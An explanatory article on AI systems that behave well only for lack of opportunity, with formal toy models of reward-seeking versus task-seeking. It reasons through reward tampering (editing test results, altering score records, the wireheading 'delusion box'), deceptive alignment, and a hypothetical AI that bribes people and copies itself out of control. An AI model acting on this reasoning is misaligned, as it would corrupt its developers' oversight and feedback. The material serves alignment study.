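# Lack of opportunity as a source of apparently aligned AI behavior

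## What does it mean for an AI to behave well for lack of opportunity?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves well for lack of opportunity when its objective differs from the one its developers intended, but nothing it can currently do would serve that objective better than doing what they want. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with building systems that reliably pursue the aims of the people who make and use them. It matters mostly for testing, because developers judge a system by what it does with the tools and permissions it has at the time, and often give it more of both later. If the system behaved well because it had few options, wider access can change its behavior even if the system itself has not changed.

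Suppose a system writes software, is scored by automated tests it cannot edit, and has the score itself as its objective. Writing a working program may be its best route to a high score, and a system that aimed at working programs would write much the same code. "Objective" in this literature means whatever criterion guides a system's choices, and using the word doesn't imply that the system has feelings.

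### What training by reward selects

Most of the theory starts from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard vocabulary. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, with later rewards usually counting for less, and a policy's value is its average return. Training searches for policies of higher value.

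The base objective is the criterion that training uses to score a system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term to separate what a system is selected for from what it pursues, if it pursues anything. A bottle cap, for example, serves the purpose of keeping water in a bottle without pursuing it. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. When training produces an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below") and its objective the mesa-objective. A plainer name for the mesa-objective is "learned objective".

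Two nested maximizations show how a learned objective can come apart from the base objective. Write B for the base objective, U for the learned one, and θ for the system's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts:

- Training looks for the θ whose policy π(θ) has the highest expected B.
- The system with parameters θ follows the policy π(θ) that has the highest expected U.

Training affects the learned objective U only through the policy. Two objectives that lead to the same policy in training earn the same score, so the score does not favor either one.

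Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that seeks red things and an agent that seeks doors do equally well until they enter a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. In another of their examples, a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, and nothing else turns the lamp on. A system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can.

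They call a system pseudo-aligned if it behaves well on the training distribution (the range of situations that training covers) but its own objective differs from the base objective. The red-seeker is pseudo-aligned. While all the doors are red, its objective is also latent, meaning that it guides the system's choices, or would guide them, but makes no visible difference given the system's current options.

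### From faulty reasoning to missing options

Hubinger and colleagues divide pseudo-alignment into several types, of which suboptimality alignment is the closest to lack of opportunity. A system is suboptimality aligned when "some deficiency, error, or limitation in its optimization process" makes it behave as intended in training. The causes they list are all inside the system, and include limits on computation, unsound reasoning, missing information, irrational decision procedures, and "any other defect in the mesa-optimizer's reasoning process".

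The same is true of the fault in their main example, a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt completely. It would stop if it had a more accurate model of the world. They add a case they find more realistic, in which a simple strategy happens to suit the developers and a complicated one does not. The system behaves well until it has run long enough to come up with the complicated one.

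Read literally, the definition leaves out a system that reasons well but has few options. Such a system makes no mistake in doing its job, because none of its other options would serve its own objective better.

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues describes such systems as examples of proxy alignment, in which the learned objective correlates with the base objective during training. One robot's objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It keeps floors clean until it gets a way to scatter the dust back, and then it scatters the dust so that it can sweep again. Another robot's objective is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner, and it stops being useful when it comes across the soil in a potted plant. The term "proxy alignment" describes how the learned and base objectives are related, but not why pursuing the proxy did no harm earlier. The sweeping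 robot did no harm because it had no means of making the floor dusty. The reason is less clear for the second robot. The plant may have been out of its reach, or the robot may never have considered it.

In a follow-up post, *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, Hubinger wrote that the paper might have seriously understated the importance of suboptimality alignment, especially when the system lacks information. He described a system that is honest only because it has not yet worked out that deception would benefit it.

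The step from missing knowledge to missing options came in *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, a forum that carries much of the informal writing on alignment. Its author puts five conditions on a suboptimality-aligned system:

1. Its objectives differ from the base objective.
2. The strategy it follows in training, in pursuit of its own objectives, also does well by the base objective.
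3. It leaves better strategies for its own objectives unused, because it cannot take the necessary actions or because it does not know or understand those strategies.
4. At least one strategy exists that would serve its own objectives better and the base objective worse.
5. If it gains new information or new abilities to act, it will switch to a strategy of that sort.

Hubinger and colleagues included only defects of reasoning, but the third condition also covers limits on "physical capabilities", the post's term for the space of actions a model could take. The word "physical" is a little misleading, since sending an email counts. A more exact term is the feasible set, meaning the actions or plans that a system can carry out with its affordances. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that the system has in its present setting, such as tools, permissions,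 network access and time. A language model running on someone's own computer can only show that person text. Connecting it to a search engine enlarges its feasible set.

In the post's office example, an AI assistant begins by silently reading a team's group chat and offering suggestions. It does well, so the company lets it speak up and send emails. Later it presents pitch decks to management, then helps to draft press releases and analyzes confidential financial data. People grant each extension, and each gives the assistant strategies that its earlier record doesn't cover. The author compares the assistant to employees who think of themselves as honest but still steal when they get an exceptionally good chance.

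Behaving well for lack of opportunity differs from deceptive alignment, in which a system sees that its objective conflicts with its developers' and behaves well to avoid correction. A system that lacks opportunity does not need to plan far ahead, tell training from deployment, or expect training to end. It has no reason to deceive, because the action that best serves its objective is also the one its developers intend.

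The author presents the post as something like a student's critical essay, written on a first serious encounter with the field, though a May 2024 update still broadly endorses its reasoning. The post offers a definition but no evidence that any real system meets it. The author thinks the third condition holds almost automatically, since hardly any system follows the best possible strategy, and that the fourth and fifth are the hardest to meet. The second condition makes those two harder still, because an objective that earned good scores throughout training is unlikely to be very far from the base objective. The author could not think of a truly catastrophic case.

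In this wider sense, suboptimality alignment is pseudo-alignment that lasts only because some limitation keeps a system from pursuing its own objective better. Lack of opportunity is the case where the limitation is in the feasible set, or what the system can do. Distinguishing it from ignorance requires tests that change what the system can do while holding what it knows fixed, or the reverse.

### Three kinds of capability

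If we distinguish a system's options from its reasoning, a statement about what it "can do" is ambiguous. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023) resolved the ambiguity with a three-way distinction. They wrote for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, and wanted terms that an auditor could use.

| Kind of capability | What it covers | Example |
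|---|---|---|
| Absolute | What the system could do given any affordances at all | A model that can browse the web, even while it has no connection |
| Contextual | What it can do now, with the affordances it has | Browsing, once it has a connection |
| Reachable | What it can do now, plus what it could do with affordances it could obtain from here | Adding six-digit numbers by finding an online calculator |

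A model such as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with a web browser it could find a calculator page and get the right sum. The extreme case is a trained model in cold storage, which has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but can do nothing until somebody loads it.

Reachable capabilities are easy to miss because they do not appear in a list of a system's tools. The LessWrong post describes a chat assistant that has web search but no memory between sessions. It could write something striking enough that its user posts the conversation online, where the assistant could later find it, giving it a kind of memory that nobody provided. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the more practical example of a system that could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges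 because it can create cloud accounts and manage credentials. A shortage of options can therefore end because operators grant access, which immediately enlarges the system's contextual capabilities, or because the system obtains access itself.

Stix and colleagues also distinguish affordances from permissions, which are the actions a system is authorized to take. A system may have the technical access to read a social media site but no permission to publish there, or permission to publish but no access to the site. If operators use software to block publishing, it is outside the feasible set. The system then lacks the opportunity to publish, so the absence of posts is no evidence about its objective. If operators only instruct the system not to publish, publishing remains in the feasible set, and restraint does count as evidence.

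Much writing on AI risk distinguishes mainly between training and deployment. Sharkey and colleagues argue that this distinction matters only because it imperfectly reflects the affordances a system has. A system that learns online while browsing the live internet may have dangerous affordances before anyone releases it. A language model training on a fixed body of text can only output predictions for the current batch, yet its absolute capabilities may be growing a great deal. A developer who watched only for the day of release would miss the first risk, and would have no measure of how much ability the second system had gained while its access was narrow. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit for any decision that expands a system's affordances.

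The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes a similar view of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. It says the likelihood and severity depend heavily on where deployers put the system, including what permissions it has and how critical the processes around it are. It adds that competition may push deployers to spend less on limiting access.

### How one added action can end the match

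Affordances settle which actions are available. Which of them a system takes depends on its objective, and a small model is enough to show how the two combine. Let A be the feasible set. Let U(a) be the score that the system's own objective gives to action a, and V(a) the score by the objective its developers intended. (V can differ from the base objective, since developers may reward something other than what they meant.) The system's choice is:

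choice from A = the action a in A with the highest U(a)

The system looks aligned when that action also has the highest V(a) in A. U and V can disagree about everything outside A without any effect on behavior. Consider three actions:

| Action | U (system's objective) | V (intended objective) |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Alter the score record | 15 | −20 |

At first the system has no write access to the score record, so A contains only the first two actions. The system compares 10 with 0 and does the task, as would a system that maximized the intended objective, V. Then an operator grants write access. The system now compares 10, 0 and 15 and alters the record, which lowers the result under V from 10 to −20. A system that maximized V would compare 10, 0 and −20 and keep doing the task.

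Neither objective changed between the two choices, and the only new information the system needed was that it could now alter the record. Altering the record is a case of reward tampering, which means interfering with the reward channel (the chain of tests, graders, records and code that turns behavior into a reward). Reward tampering is one form of reward hacking, or scoring well by unintended means.

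Most added actions would do no harm. If altering the record had been worth 9 to the system, write access would have made no difference. The risk of failure also matters. If success were worth 15 and failure 0, the system would need a better than two-in-three chance of success to prefer the attempt to a certain 10. An added action can also end the match without changing the system's behavior. If the action scores higher than the task on V but lower on U, the system continues with the task and passes up a chance to do better by its developers.

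*Context disaster*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the same structure under the heading "more options, more problems". It sets V to zero for the outcome in which the AI is never run. The problem occurs when the policy that scores best on U has positive expected V in a narrow set of policies but negative expected V in a wider set. The example is a system whose objective is to produce smiles. With few options, it can get smiles only by doing its tasks well and pleasing people. With more, it could administer heroin or use steel fingers to stretch people's mouths. Arbital treats the "treacherous turn", in which a system foresees the conflict and puts on good behavior until nobody can stop it, as a separate problem. Arbital's policy sets contain only policies the system can understand and invent, so they widen with added intelligence as well as added equipment, whereas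 the set A in the example above changes only with equipment and access.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. They proved that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies in the same order or one of them assigns every policy the same value. Over any finite set, at least one pair outside these two exceptions is unhackable. Apart from the exceptions, an imperfect objective can therefore be safe from such reversals only relative to a restricted set of policies.

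Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean three rooms. Cleaning any room is truly worth 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns a reward of 1 and has a true worth of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0 and has a true worth of 2. The reward and the true worth rank these two options in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. If we extend the example by giving the robot a battery that lasts for only one room, the reversal disappears, because no single room is truly worth more than the attic. A bigger battery would bring it back. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is a strict standard. It establishes that some switch between the available policies would raise the reward while lowering the true worth, but a given system may never make that switch.

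The arithmetic also assumes that nobody corrects the system after it gains access. In the LessWrong post's example, a city's traffic system controls lights and lanes and has learned to keep queues at red lights short. When it gains control of digital road signs, it sends drivers on long detours, which shortens the queues but lengthens the journeys. The author acknowledges that the city would presumably still be measuring total travel time, and that continued feedback would train the detours away. Such feedback works when the harm is visible and reversible, but it helps less in the three-action example, where the action corrupts the record that the feedback would come from.

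### The analogy with human evolution

Human evolution is the usual illustration from outside AI. Natural selection takes the place of training, and its base objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, or success in passing on one's genes directly or through relatives. People enjoy sex and sweet and fatty food, but few care how common their genes are. For most of human history, those tastes led to children and survival because people had few ways to satisfy them without these results.

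Contraception gave people the option of sex without conception, which satisfies human desires about as well as sex with it but does far less for genetic fitness. Similarly, now that sugar is abundant, a liking that once steered people toward scarce energy leads many of them to eat more than is good for them. Scott Alexander's essay *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) adds that understanding this mismatch does not remove it. Alexander knows why he has a sex drive, but that knowledge doesn't make him want as many descendants as possible. He does want children, because he likes children, so human desires still match genetic fitness to some extent, though less closely than before.

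Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. One weakness, when it is applied to lack of opportunity, is that the new options arrived together with new knowledge. Chemists had to learn how hormones govern ovulation before anyone could take a contraceptive pill, and cheap sugar depended on centuries of learning about crops and refining. People never had the options without the knowledge, or the reverse, so the comparison cannot show how much the options alone would have changed behavior. Sugar separates the two better than the pill does, at least for the individual buyer. Someone who takes a pill has to understand what it is for, whereas a child in a sweet shop already likes sugar and only has to find it within reach.

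## How does lack of opportunity differ from lack of knowledge or reasoning?

A child who eats no sweets may have none within reach, may not know that a nearby tin contains some, or may be unable to open the tin. The child behaves the same way in each case, but would start eating sweets after a different change: being given some in the first case, learning what is in the tin in the second, and growing strong enough to open it in the third.

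An AI system whose objective differs from its developers' can behave well for the same three reasons. In each case there is a harmful option, meaning one that would serve the system's objective better than doing its task and would serve the developers' objective worse. The causes differ in what keeps the system from taking it:

- Lack of opportunity. The option needs a tool, a permission or an amount of time that the system does not have. To test for this, grant the access without teaching the system anything else, and see whether its behavior changes.
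- Lack of knowledge. The system has the access, but does not know that the option exists or underrates what it would gain. To test for this, supply the information and leave the system's access and training alone.
- Lack of skill. The system has the access and knows what the option is worth, but cannot plan it or carry it out. To test for this, improve the system's planning or execution while keeping its access and information the same.

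Hubinger and colleagues list missing information, unsound reasoning and limited computation together as internal defects. Separating missing information from the other two is useful because a single sentence in a prompt can supply a missing fact, while better planning usually takes more training or better supporting software.

### Adding beliefs and skill to the three-action example

In the earlier example, a system could do its task, do nothing or alter its score record. To tell the three causes apart, we need to add the payoff that the system believes an action has and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Doing the task is still worth 10 to the system. Altering the record is really worth 15 if it works and 0 if it fails. The system alters the record if it has write access and

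chance of success × believed payoff > 10

All four systems below do the task at first. For the two without write access, the listed chance of success is the chance they would have if they gained that access.

| System | Write access | Believed payoff of altering | Chance of success | Change that makes it alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 15 | 0.9 | Write access (0.9 × 15 = 13.5) |
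| B | Yes | 5 | 0.9 | Learning the true payoff (4.5 rises to 13.5) |
| C | Yes | 15 | 0.4 | Better execution, with a 0.9 chance of success (6 rises to 13.5) |
| D | No | 5 | 0.9 | Write access and the true payoff together |

A changes its behavior when given only access, while B does so when given only information. Without that information, B might wrongly expect a later check to restore most of the old score. A system that maximized the intended objective would keep doing the task through all of these changes, so if a system stops doing the task, that is evidence that its objective differs from the intended one.

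Testing one factor at a time doesn't reveal that System D would alter the record if it had both write access and the true payoff. If a tester only grants it write access, it compares 4.5 with 10 and carries on with the task. If the tester only tells it the true payoff, it still can't alter the record. Three factors that can each be present or absent give eight combinations, and good behavior is most informative when the system has the access, the knowledge and the skill.

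System C behaves well partly because it judges its own weakness accurately. If it wrongly believed that its chance of success was 0.9, it would try to alter the record and fail six times in ten. Lack of skill can therefore leave failed attempts as evidence, while lack of opportunity does not. A developer who sees a failed attempt may still mistake it for an ordinary bug.

### Ability and opportunity in philosophy

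Philosophers have long made a similar distinction about people. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) starts from J. L. Austin's observation that "he can" sometimes means that a person has an ability, sometimes that he has the chance to act, and sometimes both. Another philosopher, Alfred Mele, wrote that he is able to golf, but not just now, because he is in his office and it is too small to hold a golf course.

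The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities* (2010) calls the ability Mele keeps in his office a general ability and the one he lacks there a specific ability. It describes two equally well-trained tennis players, one at the service line with a ball and racquet, and the other with neither, miles from any court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the player on the court has the specific ability. These terms correspond roughly to absolute and contextual capabilities in AI.

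Opportunity can also exist without ability. In one of Kittle's examples, a British citizen is able to apply for a British passport even if he could not fill in the forms correctly. In Schwarz's *Ability and Possibility*, Maisy wants to open a safe but does not know the combination. Intuitively she can't open it, though she may be standing in front of it with working fingers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but arguably still knows how to ski, and could teach somebody else. Maisy could open the safe if she learned the combination, but more information would not help the instructor get down the slope.

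Kittle points out that an ability can be general in two senses. Having it may imply nothing about present opportunities, or it may work in a wide range of circumstances. In his example, Marvin can memorize a shuffled pack of cards only while he listens to one particular song, whereas Margot can do it to any music. Both keep the ability while no music is playing, but Marvin could use his in far fewer situations. Similarly, an AI system might be able to alter a score record only through an interface it had met in training. A tester who granted access through a different interface would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the system had no reason to use the access.

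### When does a model have a capability?

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin apply this philosophy to language models. On their account, a model is able to do something if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, which doesn't imply that the model has a will.

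One proposed behavioral test checks whether a model that gives the right answer is trying to do the task. If a model answers 57 when a user asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the tester changes one of the numbers and then, separately, the wording. A model that is trying to add should change its answer when the numbers change and keep it when only the wording does. If the user has told the model to answer 57 to everything, it gives the right sum without trying to add, and the test shows this because the answer stays at 57 when the numbers change.

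Harding and Sharadin define a model as the function its parameters compute, and treat prompts, filters and connected software as background conditions. If a perfect content filter stops every output of some harmful kind, the model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the ability in that deployment, so the filter "masks" the ability. In the terms used here, the filter takes away an opportunity. If someone removes the filter, the outputs can reach users even though the model has learned nothing new.

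They argue that training from human feedback, by contrast, mostly leaves a model's underlying abilities intact and makes the model less likely to try to do harmful things. Part of their evidence is that people can often bring the harmful behavior back with an unusual prompt or a little further training.

A model may do no harm because it does not try to, which is what developers hope for. Harding and Sharadin's procedure for measuring ability discards the outputs in which a model did not try, since these cannot show whether it would have succeeded. But those outputs are the useful ones for judging a model's objectives. If a model has the access, knowledge and skill to do something harmful and still does not try, its restraint is evidence about its objectives.

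### An agent that became too good at chopping trees

In an early experiment, a system's good behavior ended when it gained skill, though its access had not changed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue an unintended goal, even though the reward in training was correct. In one of its examples, an agent in a simulated 10-by-10 grid earns 1 point for each tree it chops down.

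The grid holds at most ten trees, and new ones grow faster when more are standing. Under Shah and colleagues' formula, the chance of a new tree is about 29 percent when nine trees remain, about 9 percent when one remains, and one in a million when none remain. The best long-run policy is therefore to chop sparingly when trees are scarce. The agent learned continuously in 256 copies of this world, which were never reset.

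At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grids usually held all ten trees. As it learned to chop, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. It kept chopping even when only one to three trees were left, and soon most grids had no trees. The agent then earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the trees recovered. By the end it hardly chopped when six or fewer trees were standing, and most grids held between six and nine. In a version where no tree could grow on an empty grid, the agent never recovered from the deforestation.

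Shah and colleagues point out that until its reward peaked, the agent always gained by getting better at chopping, so its training up to that point fitted "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" equally well. The agent had the same moves available throughout, so its early lack of skill had protected the trees.

The experiment is weaker evidence about objectives. The agent had no experience of a bare grid before it created one, so even an agent that aimed to maximize long-run reward might have made the same mistake out of ignorance. Its later recovery suggests that missing knowledge was part of the cause. Shah and colleagues do not claim that their agents represent goals internally, and they say that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so these examples reveal little about how common it is. The experiment does show that a system can look restrained because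 it is incompetent, and that ordinary learning can remove the restraint.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) comes closer to testing the factors separately. Its experiments gave agents a flawed "proxy" reward and varied model size, training length, the precision of the available actions, and the noise in the agents' observations. Model size and training mainly affect skill, while finer actions add options and clearer observations add information. Larger models earned more proxy reward but less true reward. However, a larger model is a different system, so this comparison cannot show that a single system with a fixed objective would change its behavior as it became more skilled.

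Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which the missing factor is knowledge. A company trains an AI to write code changes and gives it internet access so that it can look things up. The AI's actual goal is to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts its changes, and for a long time the best way to do that is to write useful code. Then it learns from its reading that it is a neural network under human supervision, and it thinks of a plan to steal money and bribe people to click. The AI had internet access all along, but at first it did not understand its own situation.

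### Where the three causes overlap

A system that is given a tool is usually also given a description of it, so it gains knowledge as well as access. Sharkey and colleagues consider a model that cannot carry out cyberattacks by itself. If its instructions include the documentation for attack software, it may learn enough from it to become dangerous. Simply comparing a system's behavior before and after it gets a tool would therefore mix the effects of access, knowledge and skill.

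Testers can help separate the effect of a tool's description from the effect of access by adding an intermediate condition, in which the system reads the full description and a statement that the tool is not connected. Any change in behavior then comes from the description. If the tester next connects the tool and tells the system so, any further change comes from access. This works only if the system believes what it reads, because it chooses among the options it thinks it has. For example, it might try to use a disconnected tool if it thinks the tool works.

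A system can also use its skill to gain access. The AI in the "merge" story breaks into other computers to run copies of itself, which nobody gave it permission to do. Sharkey and colleagues likewise warn that a highly capable future system might copy itself out of its developer's control. To raise a system's skill while holding its access fixed, a tester must therefore keep its permissions unchanged and also block, or at least record, any access it obtains for itself.

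If the feasible set contains every action a system can actually carry out, a lack of skill shrinks it just as a lack of tools does. Lack of opportunity is still distinct because a change outside the system, such as a new permission, is enough to end it.

A very low chance of success has much the same effect as a missing option. If an attempt to alter the score record had a 1 in 10 chance of working, the system would give up a guaranteed reward of 10 to try it only if success were worth more than 100. Unlike a missing option, though, an unlikely one becomes attractive if the reward for success is large enough. It also becomes more attractive if the system can keep trying. Twenty independent attempts at 1 in 10 have about an 88 percent chance of at least one success, so if failed attempts carry no penalty, a system with more time can become likely to succeed without becoming more skilled.

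Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a text-only model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that performs it. Availability is therefore a matter of degree, which suits cases of low probability but is less useful for separating a model's options from its objectives. A model might be unlikely to produce a threatening message because it cannot write one, or because it can but its objective gives it no reason to. On this measure, the message would count as equally unavailable in both cases.

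### Having no opportunity and waiting for one

Lacking an opportunity also differs from knowingly waiting for one, as a deceptively aligned system does. Only the waiting system's good behavior depends on whether it expects wider access later, so in principle a tester could tell the two systems apart by convincing each that it will never get that access. The waiting system would lose one reason for restraint and might settle for a smaller harmful option it already had, while the other would behave as before. In practice, a capable system might not believe the tester. Shah and colleagues hope that researchers could catch deceptive models by examining their internal computation for signs that they "know" their behavior is unintended. That method may find nothing in a system that lacks opportunity, because the system has not yet done or planned anything its developers would object to. Such a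 system can also start waiting without any change in its access, if it works out that access is coming and that good behavior will bring it sooner.

### Who can remove each limit

Developers and the companies that deploy their systems have the most control over access. According to Sharkey and colleagues, access depends on how widely a system is distributed, which tools and interfaces it has, whether it learns while online, and what guardrails surround it. Most of these are decisions someone can review in advance, and a company can often withdraw a permission that causes trouble. The company loses that control if it publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them, since anyone with a copy can connect the model to whatever they like. It can also lose control if the system gets access by itself.

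Knowledge is harder to restrict than opportunity. *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment* mentions several ways a system could discover a better strategy for its own objective, including searching for longer, reading something online and cooperating with other models. A user could also supply the missing fact without realizing it matters. The post notes that a long search would require some memory of the strategies already tried. Clearing a system's memory between sessions could therefore slow this kind of discovery, but the system could still find the same idea on a web page.

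Skill mostly comes from the developer's efforts to improve the product, though users can add to it. Harding and Sharadin argue that prompting a model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed at what it tries, without changing what it tries to do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why such improvements can backfire. If a system plans with a mistaken measure of what is good, a more accurate model of how the world responds to its actions makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

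A developer could deliberately limit a model's skill. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several earlier works on reducing the risk from badly specified objectives by limiting how hard a system optimizes. But the same planning ability often makes a system useful, so a developer that relies on this limit has a commercial reason to remove it. By contrast, a developer can keep withholding a permission through many versions of a model, though a more skilled version may find a way around the restriction.

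## Why do reward-seeking and task-seeking AIs look alike while reward is out of reach?

A reward-seeker chooses actions because it expects them to earn reward, while a task-seeker chooses them because it expects them to get the assigned task done. The two behave alike as long as doing the task is the best available way to earn the reward. In an example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, people want an AI to put an apricot on a plate, and a reward button sends it a signal when it does. They intend putting a real apricot on the plate to be the only effective way to get the signal. A sufficiently advanced AI would have other ways, such as changing what the button does to its input or taking over the channel that carries the signal. Until an AI has such abilities, it will fetch apricots whether it seeks the signal or apricots on plates.

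### When the record tracks the task

Suppose each action a has two results. The task outcome, T(a), measures how well the action gets the task done. The recorded outcome, M(a), is whatever the reward channel registers, such as a test result or a rating. The reward, R(M(a)), is higher for better records. A task-seeker takes the feasible action with the highest T(a), and a reward-seeker takes the one with the highest R(M(a)).

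The record tracks the task if there is an increasing function f such that M(a) = f(T(a)) for every action in the feasible set. In that case:

reward for action a = R(f(T(a)))

Since R and f are both increasing, an action with a higher T always earns a higher reward, so the two systems rank all feasible actions in the same order.

As in the earlier three-action example, a single added action can break the agreement:

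| Action | T (task outcome) | M (recorded outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a working program | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Write a program with a serious bug | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edit the test results | 0 | 1 |

If both systems can edit the test results, the reward-seeker does so and the task-seeker keeps programming. If editing could only raise M to 0.7, the reward-seeker would prefer editing to writing the buggy program, but both systems would still choose to write the working program.

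The condition that M tracks T for every feasible action is hard to meet. If the tests only check whether a program runs, a careful program and a careless one can produce the same record, and a reward-seeker has no reason to prefer the careful one. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, calls the likely result "Potemkin work", meaning work that is good only in the ways somebody might check. A reward-seeker can therefore do worse work than a task-seeker without tampering with the reward channel. The two match most closely on tasks where checking is easy and thorough.

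When results are uncertain, the two AIs agree about every gamble only under a stricter condition, which is that the reward rises in a straight line with T. For example, suppose the choice is between a guaranteed T of 0.6 and a gamble equally likely to give 0.2 or 0.9, which averages 0.55. A task-seeker that maximizes average T takes the guaranteed result. If the reward is T squared, the guaranteed result earns 0.36 while the gamble averages 0.425, so the reward-seeker gambles.

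### Reach is a matter of degree

When tampering might fail, a system again has to weigh its chance of success, p, against the reward it expects for honest work, h. If successful tampering earns 1 and detected tampering earns 0, a reward-seeker tampers when:

p > h

On a task where honest work earns a reward of 0.8, a reward-seeking AI tampers only if its chance of success is above 0.8. On a harder task where honest work earns 0.2, the threshold is 0.2. An AI with a 50% chance of success would therefore work honestly on the easy task and tamper on the hard one, even though its objective, skill and access are the same. A developer who tested it only on easy tasks would see nothing wrong. Redwood Research expects that developers might notice reward-seekers when they make brazen attempts to rescue an episode that is going badly.

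Penalties raise the threshold. If a failed attempt earns d, the condition becomes p > (h − d)/(1 − d). With a penalty of −1 for detection, the threshold rises to 0.9 on the easy task and 0.6 on the hard one. If failed attempts go unnoticed and the system can still do the task afterwards, d equals h and the threshold is zero, so any chance of success is enough.

Some alternatives to honest work also bring less reward than they seem to. Suppose developers train an AI in a simulation that includes simulated human raters, while real people outside it assign the actual ratings. If the AI understands this, it gains nothing by forcing the simulated raters to approve of its work, because the real raters would see the coercion and give it a low rating. Training then reinforces its restraint. The same AI could have a reason to coerce the real raters if it gained the means, since their approval determines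 its reward.

### Controlling the input instead of the world

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) is an early formal treatment of what happens when reward comes within reach. In the paper, an agent receives every observation from the rest of its environment through a "delusion box", which runs a program that the agent can supply. The program initially leaves the observations unchanged, but a reinforcement-learning agent can replace it with one that always reports the maximum reward of 1.

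The agent does not know at the start that the box exists. If P is its estimate of the probability that it does, using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, where r̄ is the expected reward without the box. The second term generously assumes that the agent could earn the full reward if there were no box. Comparing the two gives:

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The agent is sure to use the box past this point, though it may start earlier. The bound is about 0.83 when r̄ is 0.8, and about 0.56 when r̄ is 0.2. As in the simpler example, an uncertain shortcut is more attractive when the agent can expect little reward from acting honestly.

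Ring and Orseau also considered agents with other objectives. One pursues a goal but judges success by its observations, so it uses the box to produce the observations it wants. Another earns utility by predicting its inputs, so it uses the box to make them predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid constant use of the box, which would hide the parts of the world it has not yet learned about. A system that aims at evidence of a finished task can therefore behave like a reward-seeker. Here, "task-seeker" means a system whose objective is about the task itself.

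The results depend on strong assumptions. The agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly but that no real computer could run. They have explored enough to think the box probably exists, they can program the box however they want, and at first nothing in the environment can harm them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

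*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a notation for the same problem. ("Wireheading" is an older word for taking direct control of one's own reward, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains.) Each state of the world has an inner reward, and a "self-delusion function" turns it into the reward that the agent observes. If an agent sets its sensor to report 1, the function returns 1 for any inner reward. An agent that maximizes observed reward makes the same choices as one that maximizes inner reward, as long as the function leaves rewards unchanged in every state the agent can bring about.

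### Changing the rule that assigns reward

An agent can also alter the program that scores its inputs, rather than the inputs themselves. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes both as kinds of reward tampering. It distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task its designers have in mind.

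Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks. Two numbers, each either −1 or +1, set the reward for each kind of object:

observed reward = (diamond number × diamonds in the goal) + (rock number × rocks in the goal)

The reward values are wrongly set to favor rocks at first. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects them to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also change the values itself by stepping on certain tiles. A reward-maximizing agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal, its observed reward would be 3 and its intended reward −1. If a wall closed off the tiles and the only route to the goal led past the user, the same agent would deliver only the diamonds.

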